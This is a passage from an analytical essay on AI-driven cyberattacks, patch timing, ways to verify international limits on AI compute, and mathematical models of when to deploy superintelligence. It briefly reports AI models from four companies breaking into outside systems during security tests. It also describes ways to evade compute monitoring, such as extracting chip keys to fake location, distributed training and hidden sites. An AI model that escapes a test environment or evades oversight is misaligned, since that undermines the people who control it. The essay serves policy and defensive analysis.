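Toner proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI abilities into defensive software and plan for recovery from major attacks. Delaying open releases or improving forecasts would lengthen the buffer, because Toner counts it from when people can clearly foresee a capability. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if somebody finds a way to greatly improve the hacking abilities of models that have already spread.

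Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for two slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap has widened since. The gap is shorter for general ability, where Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind in December.

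These figures overstate how much time defenders have against some attackers, because criminals can also buy illicit access to closed models. Defenders may have almost no time against those criminals.

### Whether six months is enough to patch

Suppose a new frontier model can find flaws that earlier models missed. Defenders then have about six and a half months to find those flaws, write patches and get users to install them before an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

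Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organisations patched vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. After 30 days, 85% remained unpatched, falling to 47% after 60 days, 20% after 180 days and 8% after a year. The table assumes that finding a flaw and writing its patch takes 90 days, a deadline researchers often give software makers before publishing a flaw. It uses 30-day months and fills the gaps between Verizon's figures by assuming a steady percentage decline.

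| Adaptation window | Days left to install the patch | Share still unpatched when the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 | 85% |
| 6.5 months | 105 | 34% |
| 10 months | 210 | 17% |

Under Epoch AI's estimate, about 34% of the vulnerabilities would still be open when open-weight models caught up. AI can shorten the first stage, finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If that stage took 30 days instead of 90, the share would fall to about 22%. Installing patches twice as fast would instead lower it to about 17%.

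Verizon's figures predate the recent surge in AI-found vulnerabilities and cover flaws that organisations had unusually strong reasons to fix. Organisations probably patch ordinary flaws more slowly.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that a patch gives attackers no help. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and comparing the old code with the new can reveal the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for a web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The six-month lag therefore offers little protection once a fix is public. Protection depends instead on the time between publishing the fix and installing it, which may have to shrink from weeks to hours.

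Meanwhile, the number of patches is growing. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. One update can contain hundreds of patches, so the work of installing them grows more slowly than their number. But each update may need testing, and a hospital that can test and install 20 updates a month but receives 30 will be 60 behind after six months.

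### What the autumn figures count

In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But in September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

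On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software built for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illicit access to closed ones. Toner described a similar danger, in which new tools make existing models more useful to attackers. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The agency did not say how many attacks it had seen, so its statement can't be used to calculate the size of the rise.

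Japan publishes counts of personal data breaches, which businesses there must report within three to five days of discovery. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily average rose from about 10 that month to about 52 in early October.

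That doesn't mean attacks rose fivefold. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = successful attacks × victims per attack × share of victims who discover and report the breach

Reports could rise fivefold even if the number of successful attacks only doubled. To use invented numbers, this would happen if the typical attack hit twice as many companies in October as in September and the share of victims reporting rose by a quarter. A new rule probably does not explain an increase in reporting, since reporting has been compulsory since 2022, but publicity could have led more companies to check their systems.

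The number of victims per attack can change dramatically. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one company's customer-data service on 13 November that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed its own report, this attack would produce more reports than the regulator received between April and mid-October. A private survey that separately counts cases at service providers found 52 in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer, which suggests that attacks on such providers did increase. It is less certain how many of these attacks used AI, because a breach report doesn't necessarily identify the attacker's tools.

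The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not name the culprits or the American agencies they had targeted. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the warning contained no incident count, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The warning centred on Artex, an open-source security-testing tool that appeared in July and was being misused by attackers within weeks. Artex was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but about 90% of the 8,427 Artex control panels that researchers found exposed online first appeared after that date, which suggests that removing a tool after its release achieves little. Some of these panels belong to researchers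 or legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

The British, Japanese and American evidence makes a real rise in AI-assisted attacks very likely, but it doesn't show how large the rise is. Researchers could measure it better by keeping a fixed set of decoy computers online and recording every attempted break-in, because the count wouldn't depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks. They would still have to account for attackers who recognise decoys.

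### Bugs found, bugs fixed

A rise in discovered vulnerabilities is harder to interpret than a rise in attacks, because someone must find a flaw before anyone can fix it. In late October, after a run of critical disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that heavily strained emergency responders could be a sign of the system working. That is reasonable if patches reach users quickly, but if they don't, attackers can also learn from each disclosure where to look.

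Governments are using AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. The NCSC's annual report describes Project DROMOS, a four-week British pilot that officials expanded into live government networks. It found hundreds of potential security problems there, some of them critical. The British government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks.

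Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that it favours attackers for now. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders have no such signal, and a mistaken automatic fix can shut down the service it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky step. In its annual report, the NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. Both views can be right, because control of a system helps only an owner who has the staff, money and authority to change it quickly.

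### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Formal verification could remove some flaws before attackers look for them. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, whereas testing shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tested. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the person or AI model that wrote it.

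Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models that write the proofs could greatly reduce that labour, though people would still have to decide which properties matter.

A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided it runs one task at a time. This would be valuable because memory errors have caused many of the worst vulnerabilities, and ordinary testing can't try every input. But the proof wouldn't cover longer inputs or a version of the program that runs several tasks at once. The program could also still send private data to the wrong person, unless someone had proved a property that rules this out.

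A proof about code also can't prevent an attacker from using a stolen password. The NCSC gives a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs as examples of weaknesses that AI can now find in minutes. Over the summer, AI models from four companies reached outside systems during security tests. In most cases, according to Martin, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of these incidents. Proofs could greatly reduce one important class of flaw, but attackers would still have many of the easiest ways in. Proofs also protect only users who install the verified version.

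### Old systems and unpatched users

An attacker needs only one way in, so the slowest part of a network matters more than the average. If an organisation has n computers that attackers can reach, and each has an independent chance u of lacking an important patch, then:

chance of at least one open computer = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If each of 100 computers has an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 63%, so an organisation can patch 99% of its computers and still probably leave an opening. AI makes this worse because it can search every computer with little effort, whereas a human attacker might have missed the unpatched one.

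Some computers can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer supports them. Owners keep them because replacement is expensive, or because a machine that runs a factory or a hospital scanner works only with old software. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap". Even attackers with links to foreign governments often exploit vulnerabilities that already have a patch. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Liability could improve new products, but it would do little for a system whose maker has closed.

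### Did defenders use the window?

AISI recorded large jumps in the cyber abilities of frontier models in April 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models would have reached that level in October or November, about when the attacks increased. The timing fits an adaptation window, but it doesn't prove that these capabilities caused the attacks. The rise began in September, before open-weight models would have caught up, and the NCSC says the tools exploited familiar weaknesses that typical attackers could already have used.

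Defenders used the time unevenly. Software makers found and fixed flaws at record rates, and some government networks were searched with AI. But many organisations left available patches uninstalled, and Cyber Shield had reached only its first phase of funding by November, when time was running out. The NCSC believes established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so the main failure was probably in applying known precautions rather than inventing new ones.

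The most direct measure of whether defenders use a window would be the share of exposed systems that have the relevant patches on the day an open-weight model matches the earlier frontier. Researchers could estimate this by scanning a fixed sample of systems every month. They should report the slowest tenth as well as the median, and count unsupported systems separately. Investigators could also report the share of successful break-ins that exploited a flaw whose patch was more than 30 days old. If that share fell while attempted attacks rose, defences would be improving.

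A new window for defenders has already opened. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, NCSC advised organisations to take steps such as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. If the present lag holds, open-weight models will reach the same level around mid-2027. Researchers who begin measuring patch coverage now could see whether defenders use this window better than the last.

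## Verification technology: whether a promise about AI can be checked

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its promises, without relying on its word. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country that holds back while its rival rushes does worse than if it had rushed too, so it needs evidence of what the rival is doing. That evidence is harder to get for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out.

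To verify an agreement to limit AI, governments would need to check where the chips are, what large clusters of them are running, whether any training run exceeds the agreed limit, and whether anyone is hiding a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by RAND researchers, examines how to do this, but only for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

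### Where the chips are

The usual starting point is a registry that records each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. This is feasible because few factories make such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023. But a registry shows only where chips are supposed to be, so someone has to check that its records are accurate.

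On-site inspection is the most direct way to check a promise about AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure in which the owner sends an inventory and a floor plan in advance. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the official records, check that the machines work, and photograph them. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro cheated such an inspection by using non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

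A cheaper method is to ask the owner to send particular chips, chosen at random, to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The formula for unpatched computers applies here. If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many chips the owner has. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 45%. Embassy staff would also have to recognise a counterfeit with the right serial number.

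Chips can also help prove their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can add delay, but this only makes the chip look further away. To make it look nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device close to the server, or take over the server. The check can't find a chip that is in a warehouse or disconnected.

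According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this method typically reveals only the country, whereas on-site inspectors see the data centre's layout and equipment. It is also cheap, with Avellar and Grunewald estimating the software at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

Nvidia is developing a version of this check for its chips, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do it. Foster acknowledged that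 they never put this in writing.

### What the clusters are running

A chip can be exactly where its owner says and still be training a forbidden model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check that works with existing chips:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that the AI servers send and receive.
2. The taps turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the contents. The other government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
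3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching data into an isolated computer inside the facility.
4. That computer re-runs the work, compares the results and releases only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

Re-running the work is useful only if the same input always gives the same output. AI chips round numbers, and small rounding differences seemed unavoidable, so a cheat could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector who knows certain details of the set-up can reproduce the results of modern software for running trained models, down to the last bit.

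A network tap can miss computation that sends no data over the link it monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and focuses on models that serve customers. A training run can last for weeks while sending very little data outside, so detecting one would require additional taps between the chips or a separate account of the cluster's total work.

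The isolated computer would handle a company's most valuable secrets, including its models. Cankaya therefore wants the data never to leave the building, even encrypted. Neither government would trust chips made by the other, so the design has several devices from different suppliers compute the same hashes and compare them.

False alarms are a further problem. In an invented example, if inspectors checked 10,000 records a day and hardware faults spoiled one in 100,000, they would get a false alarm about every ten days. The agreement would collapse if they treated every alarm as a violation, but real cheating could go undetected if they dismissed them all. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

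Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Cankaya uses a condition from cryptography, under which a government that wants to avoid exposure will comply if:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

However, even perfect monitoring won't deter a government that believes the benefits of superintelligence would outweigh any punishment. Monitoring would still give other governments a warning, which helps only if they have time to respond.

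### Whether training exceeds a limit

Inspectors can check a limit on training by working out how much computing a cluster could have done and subtracting the work they have verified. The total is:

capacity = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × time

A cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that speed, performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors need to account for just over a third of the cluster's work. To rule out one of 10²⁵, they need to account for about 94%. Unexplained work also adds up across sites. If ten such clusters each had 1% of their work unexplained, together they could have run more than 10²⁵ secret operations.

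Power meters and other sensors help show how hard chips worked. They expose few secrets, but without other evidence they can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software trained on power, network and chip-activity data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

The owner could also save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can re-run a randomly chosen stretch and check whether it leads from one copy to the next. This could confirm that a declared run happened as described, but inspectors would still need the accounting above to rule out undeclared runs.

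Chips that report their own workload could provide the most precise verification. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its software is approved, and it later signs a report of what it ran or how many operations it performed. In principle, the report could disclose only the agreed facts. Nvidia's H100 chip already has some of these features, but Ansari notes that current versions do not cover work spread over many chips, which includes all frontier training. A state with specialised laboratories could also extract keys from individual chips, or have the factory insert a flaw that affects all of them. Some designs let an outside authority switch chips off remotely, and countries that import chips are unlikely to give foreigners that power.

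Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a simpler physical limit. Inspectors would let small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time, exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. They would not need to see any code. The chips could still answer users' questions, because each answer takes only a few kilobytes of text. Training a model with a trillion parameters across several groups would be slow, because each full update means exchanging about two terabytes, which takes over four hours at one gigabit a second. But developers are learning to train with far fewer exchanges, so the limit may not stay effective for long.

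### Hidden sites and the people who know about them

None of these methods applies to a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can detect the heat of a large site, and electricity records can reveal unusual demand, but a government might disguise both. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This works less well for chips that owners bought before tracking began. Nuclear inspections had a similar gap in the 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

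People may be the best source of information about hidden sites. A secret project needs engineers, builders and managers, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. But their decisions aren't independent if the government picks loyal staff and threatens anyone who speaks. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods could expose secrets unrelated to the agreement, so Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public channels for whistleblowers.

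They combine all this into six layers: features built into chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat would have to defeat every one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still conclude that verification of data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

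### How mature the methods are

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles. Level 3 is a proof of concept, level 4 a working version in a laboratory, level 6 a prototype tested in realistic conditions, and level 9 a system proven in actual use.

Ansari sorts 20 methods into four bands on this scale, and the table uses those bands where they exist. The levels for network taps and for whistleblowers and interviews are rough estimates based on pilots and precedents.

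| Method | Readiness level | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | 7–9 | Available now |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | 7–9, though their effectiveness is unclear | Little preparation |
| Power monitoring | 7–9 for finding large sites, 4–6 for recognising AI work | Available now for large sites |
| Chip registry | 4–6 | About a year |
| Location checks by signal delay | 4–6, or 2–3 with strong protection against tampering | About a year for the basic version |
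| Bandwidth limits | 4–6 with external equipment, 1 if built into chips | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps with re-running | 3–4 | A few years |
| Re-running stretches of training | 2–3 | Several years |
| Chips that attest to their workload | 2–3 for use between rival states | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread |

By the last estimate, if chip makers began work at the end of 2026, self-reporting chips would be in wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. An agreement within the next few years would therefore have to rely on inspections, people and devices that engineers can add to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think one such device, a secure processor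 that sits next to an AI chip and monitors it, could be designed and tested in less than two years.

A few teams have begun testing verification methods on hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is testing network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. The second kind of test is more informative for a treaty, because a method that works with a helpful owner may fail against a hostile one.

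The field is tiny. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head (tomsmilton) estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Amodo would benefit from more funding, but the estimate fits a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said the tools for pacing AI are lacking.

### The off switch

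The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to build the means to stop AI development before they decide whether to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI work on demand. A "halt" is a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field is justifiably confident that it can proceed safely, which might take decades. The paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, such as which chips governments would need to monitor during a halt and how they should respond to an emergency.

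Barnett and Scher believe that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction, but they argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to stop. Carlsmith similarly separates building that ability from using it. A reasonable objection is that it could also be used to suppress competitors or political opponents. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In the cryptographic version of this idea, a large training run can't start without every party's digital signature. Ansari puts this version at level 1.

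Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, the owner must power them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Checking that chips are off takes much less technology than checking what they are running, and a chip with no power can't train anything. A strict halt may therefore be easier to verify than a mild slowdown that lets companies run some models but not others. But a halt is probably harder to agree on, because every idle chip costs its owner money. Better verification technology would make less drastic agreements possible.

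### When fewer chips are enough

All methods that count chips become weaker as developers learn to do more with each one. If a dangerous training run needs N₀ chips today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

N = N₀ / gᵗ

Suppose N₀ is 100,000 and g is 3. The same run needs about 3,700 chips after three years and 1,200 after four. By then, the run is near or below the size of the smallest projects Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch.

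Small gaps in a registry therefore become more dangerous with time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, before its November update, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan involves tracking 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000, enough in the example above for three dangerous runs at first and about 80 after three years.

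Developers could also cheat by spreading a training run over many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These are far smaller than frontier models, and it isn't clear whether the technique can keep up as frontier models grow. A limit on training is also poorly suited to covering two other ways to improve a model. Developers can modify an existing model with typically less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally, or have it use more computing when it answers.

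Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year, but would then have to monitor more universities and ordinary businesses. They could also restrict research into more efficient training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers ways to oversee AI research, but a small team with a new idea is much harder to find than a warehouse full of chips. Chip-based verification probably works best for gaining a limited number of years.

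### What happened to the nuclear test ban

The nuclear test ban is an example of verification methods improving over decades. In the summer of 1958, experts from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to decide whether a test ban could be verified. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November while they negotiated.

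Within months of the experts' estimate, data from new American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American scientists also calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker signal. Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the new data. AI verification is vulnerable to a similar setback if governments base an agreement on methods that nobody has tried to defeat.

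The moratorium had no inspections and was not legally binding. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision in July. Instruments could detect an explosion, but not preparations for one. A government could likewise obey a halt on AI training while building data centres and planning the next run.

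Talks on a complete ban then stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but not underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. An AI agreement could similarly restrict only what is easy to detect, such as giant training runs, and push development towards smaller or better hidden ones.

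Detection of nuclear tests kept improving. An American research programme, Project Vela, paid for better seismology and for satellites that could spot explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped bring into force, in 1990, a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Governments adopted a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996 and began building a global network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, most of which now operate. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including one in 2006 of less than a kiloton.

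Yet the comprehensive treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Verification had become far better than what the experts of 1958 could offer, but governments had become less willing to agree. The effort still had some value, since North Korea was the only country to declare a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025. But this restraint is voluntary, and governments can abandon it without breaking a treaty in force.

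Good verification can therefore remove one reason for refusing an AI agreement, but it can't make governments want one. In Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 people, participants disagreed about how much a proven system would change leaders' decisions. They also found almost nobody in China working on verification for treaties. One sign of progress since then is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers on ways to turn goals for AI into claims that each country could check. A stronger sign would be an AI version of the 1988 experiment, with American and Chinese engineers each trying to cheat the other side's monitors in a working data centre.

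## How long it pays to wait: the timing models

Governments that could verify a halt to AI development would still have to decide how long it should last. Several researchers have built mathematical models of that decision, which compare the risk of deploying superintelligence too early with the harm that other dangers do in the meantime. Their answers range from launching at once to waiting for decades.

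### The basic trade-off

The simplest timing model comes from Binder (2021), and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as minimalist. In it, civilization faces a yearly chance m of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, until somebody deploys superintelligence. If deployment at time t goes well, which has probability p(t), humanity is permanently safe. Otherwise humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up safe.

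Let S(t) be the chance that civilization survives until time t without superintelligence. It shrinks by a fraction m each year, so S′ = −mS, where the prime means the yearly rate of change. Then:

chance of success = S × p

rate of change = S′p + Sp′ = S × (p′ − mp)

The chance of success grows for as long as p′ is larger than mp, so waiting pays while:

p′/p > m

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good deployment (p) by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction (m). If p is 80% and m is 0.1%, a year has to raise p by only 0.08 percentage points.

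Now let r be the transition risk, 1 − p, and suppose that it falls exponentially at rate k. Then p′ = kr, and waiting stops paying when kr/(1 − r) = m, which rearranges to:

r = m / (m + k)

With k at 0.1, the risk falls by about 10% a year. The best time to deploy is when the risk has dropped to about 1% if m is 0.001, or about 9% if m is 0.01. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would mean waiting 39 years in the first case and 17 in the second.

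Nobody knows m, but it can be roughly estimated. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, built an older model of the same trade-off for the years 2015 to 2100. It used the median answer from a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spread evenly over 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year, or 0.0016. These are guesses by people who work on extinction risk, but they suggest that m is closer to 0.001 than to 0.01.

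If k is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%, which implies that humanity should deploy at once however dangerous the system is. This is because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone, so deploying a system with any chance of survival is better than waiting forever. But the background risk need not stay constant. Better biosecurity, for example, would lower m and make a longer wait worthwhile.

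### Why self-interested actors accept more risk

Most decision-makers care about more than the survival of the species. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war faces a larger m than humanity, because many events would destroy that government without killing everyone. If its m is 1% and humanity's is 0.1%, it will deploy once the risk falls to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

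Publishing safety research could then backfire. Suppose the risk is 12% and a new technique cuts it to 8%, so a government that had been waiting deploys immediately. Without the technique, the risk would have fallen to 9% in about three years and the government would have deployed then. Publication therefore makes matters worse only if other people would have used those three years to restrain the government.

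### Adding institutions to the model

It is natural to read k as the speed of alignment research. But the transition risk also depends on whether officials act on a failed test, whether rivals trust each other enough to hold back, and whether anyone can check that they do. The following extension of Binder's model is an illustration with invented numbers. The yearly change in risk is the sum of a technical part and a societal part:

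r′ = −kr + e

Here e is the risk that weakening institutions add each year. It is negative if institutions improve. Waiting now pays while kr − e is greater than m(1 − r), and stops paying when:

r = (m + e) / (m + k)

The table starts from a risk of 20%, with k at 0.1 and m at 0.001.

| Risk added each year by eroding institutions | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
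| None | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 0.5 points | 5.9% | 28 years |
| 1 point | 10.9% | 24 years |
| 2 points | Already reached at 20% | None |

In the last row, technical work removes 2 points of risk in the first year and institutional erosion adds 2, so waiting achieves nothing. In the middle rows, moderate erosion barely shortens the wait but leaves far more risk at the end, because erosion adds the same amount every year while technical work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. As the risk falls, technical work therefore removes less. With half a point of erosion a year, the two cancel once the risk reaches 5%, and further waiting would not lower it.

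### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom instead asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive. This "person-affecting" standard gives no weight to people who might exist later. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease is also fatal, just as about 170,000 people already die every day.

The first calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

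(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result compares launching now with never launching and ignores the option of launching later at a lower risk, so it does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It also treats the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. The 97% limit depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

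The standard itself is the larger problem. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so a 50% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of half the population. But in the second case, the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom leaves the analysis that counts future generations for other work, and does not derive a policy from the current one.

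### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

Once Bostrom allows for delay, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is nearly Binder's formula, but m₀ is an individual's yearly chance of dying (1/40, or 2.5%) instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The term m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400). The table combines the thresholds from this formula with some of Bostrom's waiting times.

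| Fall in risk each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

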